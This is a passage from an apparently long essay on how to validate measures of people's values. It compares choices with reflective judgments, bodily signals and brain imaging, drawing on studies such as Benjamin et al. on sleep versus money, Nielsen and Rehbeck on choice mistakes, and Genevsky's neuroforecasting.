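where r(o) is the value of the outcome in itself, and each impact is the difference that the person believes the outcome makes to something else she cares about. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. Suppose that staying well is worth 100 points more to her than catching the flu, and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. The vaccination is then worth 0.12 × 100 = 12 points. If she dislikes needles enough to subtract 3 points, it is worth 9. Someone who fears the flu just as much but thinks the vaccine is useless would put its value at −3.

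An algorithm given only Miriam's choice might infer that she likes being vaccinated. That inference would give no basis for predicting that she also washes her hands in flu season. The formula uses each known value to predict others, and a validity test requires such predictions.

De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience studies suggesting that people calculate expected value in roughly this way, but he does not test the formula on anyone's values. An analyst could easily explain away results that contradict it. If Miriam valued vaccination at 30 points instead of 9, the analyst could attribute the difference to r(o) or to a wish to protect her grandmother. Likewise, her vaccination is uncertain evidence that she fears the flu, because her employer may have required it.

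A fair test would therefore measure people's beliefs separately and fix the predictions in advance. Researchers could ask people how bad the flu would be, how much the vaccine reduces the risk, and how much they dislike the injection, then predict how much each person would pay for the vaccine. The prediction should fit that person better than one based on someone else's beliefs. A stronger test would be an experiment in which researchers tell half the participants that this year's vaccine works twice as well as they thought. The vaccine's value to those participants should rise by the calculated amount, while their fear of the flu should stay the same.

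The same approach could test Schwartz's explanation of the circle. If achievement and benevolence conflict because success gets in the way of helping others, the conflict should be weaker among people who believe that success would make them better able to help.

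## Choices against reflective judgments

Marta drives the quickest route but concludes on reflection that safety should come first. She may not have known how dangerous the center is. If so, her driving and her judgment come from the same values but different information, and reflection has corrected a mistake. Reflection also lets her weigh consequences she overlooks when she drives out of habit, such as what a crash would mean for the children in the back seat.

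Reflection can also distort Marta's answer. Most parents would rather say that safety comes first than that they want ten more minutes in bed. She may also think of good reasons afterward for a conclusion she reached in a second. And if someone shows her that two of her answers conflict, she may change one out of embarrassment. An observer can't distinguish this from correcting a mistake, because her answers end up consistent either way.

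Reflection may also be incomplete. Suppose Marta learns how many accidents happen in the center, but not that those on the river road are more often fatal. Her considered judgment is then better informed than her habit, but it may still be further from what she would want if she knew everything.

### More sleep or more money

People can reflect on an option by predicting how it would affect their lives. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compared such predictions with choices. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample, and students at Cornell University. One of their 13 scenarios offered a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep, or one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and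 which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

| Sleep or money | Denver | National | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier with sleep, chose sleep | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Happier with money, chose money | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Happier with sleep, chose money | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Happier with money, chose sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(The Cornell column leaves out the 8% who expected no difference in happiness.)

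Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions of well-being 83% of the time. The disagreements were systematic. In this scenario, nearly everyone whose answers conflicted chose the money. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favored money more in their choices than in their predictions. When the options were a free apple and a free orange, only 5% of the answers conflicted, in no particular direction.

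The 83% depends partly on the scenarios. Someone who cares about both happiness and money gives matching answers whenever one option is better on both counts. Some respondents saw a scenario about income and leaving a legacy at three income levels. About 12% of answers conflicted at any one level, but 22% of these respondents gave conflicting answers for at least one level. The choices were also hypothetical. This isolates the effect of changing the question, but two answers on the same questionnaire probably agree more than a prediction and a real job decision would.

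Noise probably doesn't explain the conflicts, since by O'Donoghue and colleagues' test it should not move the majority from one option to the other. Given a choice between following their interests and taking a more practical career path, 62% of Cornell students expected to be happier following their interests, but only 30% chose to.

Asking the same people both questions may have exaggerated the gap, since people may assume that two similar questions call for different answers. The average gap in the share favoring an option was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 points when separate groups answered them.

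### What people trade happiness for

A choice can reflect everything a person cares about, and happiness is only one of those goals. A conflict between choice and predicted happiness would therefore count against one of the measures only if both were supposed to capture the same construct. To find the other goals, Benjamin and colleagues had the Cornell students predict how each option would affect eleven more aspects of life.

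Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in how strongly students favored an option. The other eleven aspects explained 21% on their own, and all twelve together explained 41%. After happiness, the largest weights went to a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. One extra point of happiness was associated with a 0.46-point stronger inclination to choose an option, and one extra point of purpose with a 0.12-point stronger inclination. At these rates, a student would give up one point of happiness for about four points of purpose, assuming students use the two scales in the same way.

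The small increase from 38% to 41% is an average over very different decisions. For the choice between interests and a practical career, the share rose from 24% to 37%. Predicted happiness is therefore a poorer guide to this kind of decision than to choosing a piece of fruit.

Hsee and colleagues instead argue that such conflicts arise because people mistakenly give too little weight to their feelings, since money and other things they can count seem like more rational grounds for a decision. If so, the predictions would be the better guide. Only 7% of the Cornell students said that any conflict in their answers was a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret one. But students who undervalue their feelings might not recognize this as a mistake, so their answers are weak evidence against this explanation.

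Many survey respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases it differed from the one they thought they would choose. If purpose or status were only temptations, they should matter less for what people want to choose than for what they expect to choose. But the main conclusions held when Benjamin and colleagues analyzed the wanted choices instead, so the students seem to have endorsed these other aims rather than merely given in to them.

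Social pressure could still have affected both answers. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an earlier version of the study, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) argue that such pressure would probably push people toward the lower-income option. This is less obvious for students, whose parents may want them to have a secure career.

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, covers far more aims. In it, 3,358 people made over a million hypothetical choices online involving 126 aspects of well-being. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people valued a one-point increase in each aspect on a 0–100 scale. The estimates were highest for family well-being, financial security and health, and lower for happiness and life satisfaction.

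This seems to contradict the earlier study, where happiness had by far the largest weight. But the earlier list did not include financial security, which may partly explain why students chose money they didn't expect to make them happier. The weight on predicted happiness may also have included much of the value of family and health, since people expect these to make them happy. When respondents weigh the aspects against one another, they may count less of that value toward happiness.

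The values also varied substantially within demographic groups but not between them. An AI system could therefore learn little from a user's age or sex about what she wants.

### Letting people correct their choices

Reflection can also reveal conflicts among a person's own choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) call a choice a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by the choice after understanding both. They tested this with 110 participants, mostly students, who made decisions about lotteries for real money.

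Participants first considered six rules from decision theory. Under one rule, someone who picks lottery A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. For each rule, participants decided whether to adopt it, so that it would determine a choice for them, or to choose for themselves. On average, about 85% adopted the rule. They then chose among lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier studies. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not (30% and 24% of the time, not a significant difference). Finally, they saw each adopted rule beside the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

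The screens used neutral language and had no default answer. To measure how readily people obey any rule an experimenter shows them, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule. Under one of these, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10% of participants adopted such rules, and those who did got the same chance to revise.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules | Opposite rules |
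|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

The rate of revision toward the opposite rules serves as a baseline, much like the correlations between different traits in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. People revised their choices to fit the standard rules much more often than that, which suggests that many of the original choices were mistakes. But in one conflict in five, people changed their choices to satisfy an opposite rule that makes no sense, so a revision does not prove that someone endorses the rule.

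Leaving a conflict unresolved also doesn't show that someone has rejected the rule. The most popular rule is to take the lottery that offers the better chance of winning more than any given amount. Participants left 49% of their conflicts with this rule unresolved, though it is hard to think of a reason to reject it. Confusion or fatigue is a more likely explanation. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance.

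Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online study with 500 people, which gives more reason for caution. It focused on the independence rule, under which someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same lottery in both cases. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate, so for this rule and these participants, a revision is almost no evidence of what they endorse.

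Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to move toward the independence rule. They changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%, while those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If careful thought led people to accept the rule, one would expect the higher scorers to move toward it more often.

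Merely presenting a rule may give it authority. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that this design and its main alternative both involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

### Do the revisions last?

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell students choose between hypothetical retirement investments. Without stating any rules, they then showed the students pairs of their own choices that should match according to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For instance, one screen might show a 50% chance of entering a second 50–50 gamble, while another showed the same prospect as a single 25% chance. The students said whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Those who said it didn't could make the choices match in either direction, keep both or switch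 both. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure.

These 237 students resolved 46.0% of the conflicts they saw. To check whether the question itself prompted changes, the researchers mixed in pairs that already matched, and students made only 1.9% of these inconsistent. This shows that people don't change their answers just because someone asks about them. It doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because a matching pair contains no conflict to be embarrassed about. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better control for that pressure.

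Conflicts fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Settling each conflict by tossing a coin would also have made students more consistent, but it would not have made their answers in the two sessions more alike. The share of choices that matched across sessions was 68.1% for the initial choices and 72.2% for the final ones. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, the shares were 72.5% and 77.7%. The revisions therefore moved toward something stable, but the gain was modest compared with the fall in conflicts.

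Students said they had made a mistake at first in 45.7% of revisions, and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted in 38.4%. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball count both reasons as support for the theory, because they think deliberation helped students understand their own preferences. But the second reason is equally consistent with students constructing a preference during the survey. Students attributed only about 1% of revisions to trying to please the experimenters, though people may not notice or admit this motive.

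The revisions hardly changed how much risk students took. When students chose directly between a safe option and a risky one, the share choosing the risky option rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each stage. A statistical analysis of the choices found no systematic change in risk aversion but an estimated 70% fall in the variance of random errors. The model assumes that true preferences obey expected utility theory, so every departure counts as error. If that assumption is right, reflection made the estimate of risk preference more reliable without changing it much.

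One kind of conflict did not decline. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, even though the remaining options were identical. These conflicts occurred in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps these students regard the option they gave up as part of their situation. If so, the theory treats two situations as identical when the students see them as different.

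### When choosing changes the outcome

The act of choosing can also be part of what a person experiences. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) illustrate this with Norma, who must divide money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty keeping everything when she could have shared, so she always splits it equally. But she secretly wishes someone else would make the decision and give her the whole sum.

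A simple model by Bernheim and colleagues subtracts a penalty whenever someone passes up a more virtuous option. Suppose Norma can keep $10 or split it. Keeping it all is worth 10 to her, splitting it is worth 5, and the guilt of not sharing subtracts 8 from the value of keeping it.

| Outcome | Norma could have chosen the other | Someone else imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Norma keeps everything | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 |
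| They split the money | 5 | 5 |

Norma splits the money whenever she has a choice, because splitting is worth 5 to her and choosing to keep everything is worth only 2, given the guilt she would feel. But she would rather have someone else give her everything, which is worth 10 to her. Letting her delegate the decision to a person who will give her everything doesn't reveal this preference, because delegating would be another way of refusing to share and would bring the same guilt.

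Now suppose Nora feels no guilt but truly prefers sharing. Keeping everything is worth 2 to her and splitting is worth 5, whoever decides. Nora and Norma make the same choices, but an assistant that gave each of them the whole sum would please Norma and disappoint Nora. Similarly, Marta may avoid the river road because she would blame herself for arriving late, but she might not mind the delay if the navigation system had picked the route.

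Asking people how happy an outcome would make them includes the guilt, but the word "happy" leaves it unclear how to add up a person's many feelings. Bernheim and colleagues imagine Norman, who scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher scores are better. If he rates his happiness 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue. If he rates his satisfaction 5, he has done the opposite. We can't tell from either rating which weighting matches what he wants. Wording also mattered in the study of sleep and money. Among the Denver patients, choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction in 11% of cases and with predicted happiness in 17%.

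Bernheim and colleagues therefore estimate the weights from people's choices. In their experiment, 2,740 people divided small sums with a partner, for example by choosing either $2 for themselves and 50 cents for the partner or $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. They rated seven reactions to each option, including guilt, pride, financial satisfaction and happiness. The researchers then used a choice model to estimate how much each reaction counted. Finally, participants rated the same reactions to divisions that a computer had made, and the researchers applied the estimated weights to these ratings. If guilt counts heavily but people feel it only when they make the choice themselves, an unequal division will be worth more to them when the computer imposes it.

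Participants valued any given division more when the computer made it, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions. Choices therefore exaggerated how much people gained from the more equal division, and could even make it look as if they wanted a computer to impose the more equal division when they preferred the less equal one. Ratings of happiness and satisfaction could not replace the full set of reactions.

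People might report less guilt about an option because they have just chosen it. To check for such rationalization, the researchers had a small group rate the options before choosing, and they conclude that it did not drive their results.

The method still assumes that people ultimately want only to be in certain states of mind, which may include feelings about others. Norma might disagree, believing that her friend should have half even if she would never feel guilty about keeping it all. The method would then identify the outcome she would find most pleasant rather than the one she endorses.

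People also do not always prefer to leave decisions to others. In the same researchers' surveys about measures to improve people's own behavior, such as higher penalties for early withdrawals from retirement savings, respondents expected to benefit more if taking part was voluntary.

### Which one to follow

A person's choices and reflective judgments should agree when she has the same information, options and goal in both cases, and when it makes no difference to her who decides. The apple and orange example came close to meeting these conditions. When choices and judgments disagree, the right response depends on the cause, and different causes leave different evidence.

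| Cause of the gap | Evidence for it | What to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Choices change once the person knows the facts | Reflection |
| A slip or confusion | Revisions last, and rarely favor a senseless rule | Reflection |
| Goals besides happiness | Other goals predict the conflicts, and the person endorses them | Choice, over predicted happiness |
| Guilt or pride about choosing | The same outcome feels different when someone else imposes it | Choices combined with reported feelings |
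| Wish to look good or consistent | Revisions disappear in private or after a few weeks | Choice |

Marta's case would take a few months to test. In randomly selected weeks, the navigation system could show her the accident figures for each route before she sets out. In the other weeks, it could show her irrelevant figures, such as the number of traffic lights. If she switches to the safer road only when she sees the accident figures, she probably kept to her old route because she didn't know the risk. If the irrelevant figures change her route just as often, she is responding to the prompt itself. Her choice of route in an unfamiliar city a month after the last prompt would show whether the change had lasted.

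Marta might also know the figures, keep driving through the center, and keep saying that she shouldn't. More information would not resolve that conflict. The 28% of cases in which people would not choose what they wanted to choose may include many conflicts like hers. The system could ask her in advance whether to hold her to her judgment, but her answer would be another choice, and she might give it out of guilt.

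## Choices and statements against bodily and affective measures

Bodily and neural measures are harder to distort than statements. A driver might promise to drive more safely out of guilt, but she can't decide how much her palms sweat on the way to work. However, each signal has many possible causes besides how much a person cares about something.

### What each signal records

| Measure | What it records | What else affects it |
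|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands | Heat, movement, surprise |
| Heart rate | The combined effect of nerves that speed up the heart and nerves that slow it | Breathing, exertion, attention |
| Pupil size | Widening and narrowing of the pupil | Brightness, mental effort |
| Facial muscle activity | Electrical activity in the muscles used to frown and smile, even when no expression is visible | Talking, concentration, politeness |
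| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds | Head movement, other processes in the same region |

Psychologists often describe feelings by their arousal, which is how activated a person is, and their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Winning a prize and nearly hitting a cyclist both produce high arousal but have opposite valence. Skin conductance and pupil size mainly follow arousal. Facial muscles give more information about valence, because the muscle that draws the brows together tends to tense at unpleasant pictures and relax at pleasant ones. Brain activity is harder to classify, since one region usually takes part in several processes.

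Even a perfect measure of valence would not measure value, because a feeling is a response to what is happening now, while a value also covers things that are absent. Marta's low skin conductance on the river road shows that her arousal is low, but she may be contented or bored, or the road may need less steering. Her concern for her children's safety may produce no signal on a day when nothing threatens them.

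### Reported feelings and three bodily signals

In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) examined how closely bodily signals follow what people say they feel. They showed 51 participants 56 pictures, ranging from very unpleasant to very pleasant, for six seconds each, and recorded skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size during each viewing. Participants then rated how positive or negative they had felt and how intense their reaction had been.

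Each signal was related to the ratings differently. Pupils widened as reported arousal rose, for both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but the link was stronger for pleasant ones. The picture's brightness predicted pupil size better than arousal did. Skin conductance rose with arousal and with unpleasantness, but the two ratings overlapped so much that neither predicted it once both were in the model. Its link with arousal was stronger for unpleasant feelings, the reverse of the result for pupils. Heart rate slowed when people felt worse, and arousal did not improve the prediction of heart rate once valence was taken into account.

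The signals also agreed poorly with one another. Pupil size and skin conductance did not predict each other from picture to picture in this study, although researchers often treat them as interchangeable measures of arousal. As measures of one construct, they would therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's first criterion. Heart rate weakly predicted both. Random error must explain some of the poor agreement, because a single six-second response is a noisy measurement.

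Cuve and colleagues then looked for dimensions that would summarize the ratings and the signals together, and found two. The first, on which the ratings and signals cohere, explained 29% of the variation, with 57% of it coming from the ratings and 43% from the signals. The second explained 25%, and 99% of it came from the signals. It evidently reflects a systematic bodily response that had almost nothing to do with the feelings participants reported, which makes it method variance for an analyst who wants to measure feelings. Cuve and colleagues suggest that it was the orienting response, a reaction to anything new or significant.

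As a check, the two dimensions were used to classify pictures as negative, neutral or positive. The classification was right 50% of the time on new data, compared with 33% for guessing. But all of the improvement over guessing came from the first dimension, which includes the participants' own ratings of how the pictures made them feel. The result therefore doesn't show that bodily measures alone could distinguish the pictures.

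According to Cuve and colleagues, the few earlier studies that recorded several signals also usually found modest correlations between them, often significant only for the group and not within individual participants. Even the direction of change varied, with heart rate rising with anxiety in some studies but falling in others as unpleasant pictures became more arousing. Some of the 51 participants also departed from the group trend, with pupils that followed arousal more closely for unpleasant feelings. A wristband that interprets Marta's skin conductance by a rule fitted to other people could therefore misread her. The manufacturer could calibrate it on Marta by asking her how she feels on many drives, but her statements would then be the standard for judging the signal.

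### Predicting choices from brain activity

Researchers could instead calibrate brain imaging against choices. In 2014 the economists Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned people who were looking at pictures of snacks without choosing between them, then used the brain responses to predict which snacks the same people chose later. For each person, they fitted a model to some of the choices and tested it on others. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports that the predictions were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smith and his coauthors also extended the method to people whose choices they had not used to fit the model.

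Webb and colleagues examined why such predictions are not more accurate. They reanalyzed an experiment in which people saw 20 consumer goods in a scanner and later chose between the items in every possible pair, twice. People chose the item that had produced the stronger response 56% of the time. Inconsistent choices cannot explain the low figure. Participants changed their answer on only 9.3% of the repeated pairs, so predicting the same item each time a pair appeared could have been right about 95% of the time.

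Most of the shortfall probably comes from the scans, in which Webb and colleagues found "a startling degree of measurement error". This error weakens the estimated link between brain activity and choice, just as unreliability weakens a correlation. Even when they fitted their model to the same choices it had to explain, the brain data did barely as well as the goods' prices and quality ratings. Combining the brain data with prices and ratings worked better, so the scans may contain information that prices and ratings don't.

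Asking people predicts their choices far more accurately than measuring their brain activity. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017), 30 people in a scanner decided whether to give money to 36 documentary projects from the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. One decision, picked at random, counted for real. Activity in selected brain regions correctly predicted 57.8% of the choices held back for testing. There were only about 150 of these, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 66%. Participants' own ratings, such as how much they liked each project, predicted 86.4%, and adding the brain data did not help (85.7%). The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices.

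Better scanners would reduce the error, but they would not fix the problem that all these models learn from choices. Suppose one brain region responds to how much a smoker enjoys a cigarette and another to how strongly the sight of the packet draws her. She enjoys smoking very little but reaches for the packet whenever she sees it. A model fitted to her choices will give nearly all its weight to the second region. It may predict her smoking perfectly and still be useless as a measure of enjoyment.

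A model trained on Marta's commutes would also pick up brain activity that goes with habit, or with not knowing the accident figures. Because the analyst would have built the model to match her choices, agreement between the two would not be convergence between independent methods.

The approach can still be useful where choices are missing or distorted. An analyst could train the model on decisions they have good reason to trust, such as private choices between familiar snacks, and apply it to decisions made under social pressure. This assumes that a given level of brain activity means the same thing in both settings, an assumption that would need its own test, like the invariance tests for questionnaires.

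### Forecasting a market

Brain activity has had more success with a different task. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson also tried to forecast which of the 36 projects would reach their funding goals on the internet weeks later. They focused on the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to the prospect of reward. Participants' average choices and ratings forecast the outcomes with 52.9% accuracy, no better than chance, compared with 59.1% for brain activity. In a second study with new projects, the figures were 55.8% and 61.1%.

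The last figure, 61.1%, may be no better than predicting failure every time, since 22 of the 36 projects in the second study failed. That baseline would drop to 50% if the researchers first balanced the two outcomes, as they had done for individual choices. A separate regression gives better support, since accumbens activity was significantly related to funding in both studies.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested whether such forecasts still work when the people scanned are unlike the people in the market. They reused scans from two earlier studies, one on crowdfunding (32 people after exclusions) and one on decisions to watch online videos (33 people). The new markets consisted of 2,956 internet users who chose between the same 36 projects and 992 who said whether they would keep watching the same 32 videos. They divided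 each market into quarters by how closely its members resembled the scanned sample in age, education, employment and other characteristics.

The table shows how strongly each measure from the scanned sample correlates with the popularity of the projects or videos. The accumbens figures follow from the published regression results. Genevsky and colleagues report higher coefficients (0.66 and 0.51 for the two whole markets) because their models also adjust for activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead.

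| Market | Sample's choices | Sample's accumbens activity |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, everyone | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Videos, everyone | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Videos, least similar quarter | −0.19 | 0.46 |

Accumbens activity significantly forecast popularity in every row. The sample's choices did so only among the crowdfunders most like the sample, where they performed about as well as the brain data. Across both experiments, forecasts from choices got worse as the market became less similar to the sample (p = 0.012), but forecasts from accumbens activity did not.

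Brain activity's advantage over choices is clear for the videos but uncertain for crowdfunding, where the sample's choices narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062) and a difference between 0.47 and 0.32 could easily arise by chance. Thousands of people took part, but the correlations are based on only 36 projects and 32 videos. The brain region that forecasts behavior has also varied between studies. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson cite one in which the accumbens forecast song downloads and another in which the medial prefrontal cortex forecast calls in response to health advertisements.

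Brain activity can forecast outcomes that are not anyone's values. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021) used a group's brain activity to forecast whether share prices would change direction the next day. The group's own investment choices could not forecast this. Such a forecast is evidence about investors in general, but not about how much any participant cares about money.

### Why a group forecast does not validate one person's estimate

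Genevsky, Tong and Knutson explain their results by splitting the value of an option into two parts:

value to a person = part shared with others + part specific to that person.

One proposal is that a person's quick emotional reaction to an option, associated with the accumbens, mostly reflects the part of her choice that she shares with other people. She then weighs the option against her own memories and circumstances, which adds the part specific to her and involves the medial prefrontal cortex. Her final choice contains both parts. When researchers average choices from a small or unrepresentative sample, the specific parts do not fully cancel out, so the average forecasts poorly.

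Suppose a film project has a shared value of 4. Ana adds 3 because the film is about her home town, and Ben subtracts 3 because he dislikes the director. Their average is 4, which forecasts the market exactly but is wrong by 3 points for each of them. A measure that captured only the shared part would give Ana and Ben the same score for every film. Across people, its correlation with what they value would be zero, however well it forecast the market. If Genevsky and colleagues are right about why accumbens activity forecasts the market so well, it leaves out the individual part of value, which a system serving one person needs.

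Data from the crowdfunding study suggest that one person's scan provides little information about the shared reaction. Accumbens responses to the projects agreed across people at 0.44, compared with 0.27 for the medial prefrontal cortex. The 0.44 matches the formula for the reliability of an average over all 32 people, which implies that one person's responses have a reliability of only about 0.02 as a measure of the shared reaction. In an article from the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), Genevsky says that brains respond to appealing content in similar ways "even when our final decisions differ". That similarity is real, but it appears only after averaging across people. The other 98% of the variation in one person's responses might be her own taste or noise, and the study can't separate them because she saw each project once.

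To validate an estimate for Ana, researchers would have to show her the same projects on several days, check that her responses repeat, and then see whether those responses match her choices better than they match Ben's.

### Wanting without liking

An affective measure and a choice can disagree even when both are accurate. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that reward has two components that usually go together but depend on different brain systems. "Liking" is the pleasure of consuming something. "Wanting" is the motivational pull of a reward, or of a cue such as the smell of coffee, and it can operate without any considered desire.

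Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues believed wanting and liking were the same thing described in different words. Most researchers also thought that the chemical messenger dopamine produced pleasure. Testing this in rats required separate measures of wanting and liking. *On the physiology of jouissance* explains that researchers judge liking from the animal's facial reactions to a taste, some of which many species share, and wanting from how much effort the animal will make to get it.

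*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews experiments that changed dopamine levels in rats. Rats with more dopamine ran more eagerly toward sweet rewards, ate more and worked harder for food, while reducing or blocking dopamine had the opposite effect. Neither change reliably altered their facial reactions to the taste. This is stronger evidence than a low correlation that reward-seeking and facial reactions measure different things, because the experiments changed one without reliably changing the other.

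In *Wanting what hurts* (2025), researchers used light to stimulate particular neurons in rats, which made the rats seek out something harmful. Someone who inferred the rats' values from their choices would have concluded that they enjoyed it.

Berridge and Terry Robinson applied the distinction to addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they argue that drugs can make the dopamine system of vulnerable people lastingly more reactive. The drug and its cues then provoke more wanting, but the drug gives no more pleasure than before. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) adds that wanting grows whether liking stays constant or declines, and that cues can trigger urges for years after a person stops taking the drug.

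A validity test should therefore treat wanting and liking as two constructs, not as two methods of measuring one. Researchers could measure wanting by how hard people work for a drug and how strongly its cues catch their attention, and liking by facial reactions and ratings during consumption. In people who use the drug occasionally, all four measures should correlate, because, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes, people should normally want something in proportion to how much they like it. In addicted people, the two measures of wanting should still correlate with each other, as should the two measures of liking, but the wanting measures should correlate less with the liking measures. If the two measures of wanting also disagreed with each other, poor measurement would be a more likely explanation for the weaker correlations.

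The theory explains only some mismatches between wanting and liking. It predicts that, after repeated exposure, vulnerable people will want something out of proportion to how much they like it, especially when cues are present. Drug-induced sensitization does not explain the opposite pattern, such as when someone loves opera but never goes.

*Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* (2024) partly supports the prediction. It reports that people with compulsive sexual behavior felt more wanting than a comparison group when they viewed sexual pictures or films, but no more liking. The researchers had also expected the difference in wanting to grow as the material became more explicit, but it did not. In both groups, wanting and liking rose together as the material became more explicit, even though only wanting differed between the groups.

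The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls questions whether the brain separates wanting from liking so cleanly. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he calls the dissociation "apparent". He argues that it would be wasteful for evolution to specify goals twice, so the same reward should explain both an animal's efforts to obtain it and the emotion when it arrives. In his view, the wanting that Berridge describes is a conditioned attraction to rewards, which can influence deliberate action. Rolls and Berridge disagree about the mechanism, but on either account a cue can draw a person toward something out of proportion to the pleasure it gives, and an estimate based on her choices would then overstate how much she enjoys it.

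The distinction between wanting and liking also complicates the market forecasts. The nucleus accumbens receives input from the dopamine system that Berridge links to wanting, but it also contains one of the small sites linked to liking. A scan that averages activity over a sphere 8 millimeters across cannot separate the two signals. Genevsky and colleagues interpret the averaged activity as positive feeling in anticipation of a reward, and it forecasts which videos people will choose to keep watching. To find out whether it also forecasts which ones they will enjoy, researchers would have to ask viewers afterward whether the video had been worth their time.

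## What pattern of agreement would justify trust

Suppose Marta's questionnaire and driving record had both indicated that she values safety above time. How much we should trust that agreement depends on whether the same error could have affected both methods.

### The value of a second method

Suppose two methods are each used to infer which of two values matters more to a person. Beforehand, both answers are equally likely, and each method is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68).

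If whatever misleads one method always misleads the other, they agree every time and are right 80% of the time, so the second method adds nothing. An analyst who gives each possibility an even chance ends up in between:

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Even chance of either | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 20% | 80% |

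Agreement is also some evidence that the methods share their errors, because methods with shared errors always agree and independent ones agree only 68% of the time. In the middle row, agreement raises the probability of shared errors from 50% to about 60%.

Using more methods justifies more trust only if the methods make different errors. If confidence starts at 80% with one method, agreement among three independent methods would raise it to 98%, while agreement among ten questionnaires with the same flaw would leave it at 80%.

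The assumed 80% is probably generous. If the true difference between the two values follows a bell curve across people, a method is right 80% of the time when its estimated differences correlate at 0.81 with the true ones. Two such methods with unrelated errors would correlate with each other at about 0.65. The highest correlation between self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the trainee psychologists was only 0.46, and tasks and questions about risk agreed even less. Two equally accurate methods that correlate at 0.45 would each be right about 73% of the time. Both methods are also likely to err when a person values two things almost equally, which alone lowers the 94% to about 91% in the bell-curve model.

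How much trust agreement justifies also depends on how common the inferred value is. If nine in ten parents put safety above time, and two independent methods with 80% accuracy both indicate that Marta puts time first, the probability that she does is only 64%.

### Where shared errors come from

Two methods may share an error because they use the same wording. If Marta reads "safety" as protection from crime, her ranking and her considered judgment will both misstate how much she cares about crashes.

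False beliefs can affect every method at once. If a driver wrongly thinks that the river road has the fewest serious accidents, she may drive there, rank safety first, defend the route on reflection and feel calm behind the wheel. Her skin conductance is no more accurate than her questionnaire, because the same false belief affects both.

Social pressure can shape behavior as well as words. A driver whose insurer monitors her car has a motive to drive carefully and to call herself careful. The two measures would agree, and both might change when the monitoring stops.

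The methods may also depend on each other, as when an analyst trains a model of brain activity on choices, or a person answers a questionnaire by recalling what she did.

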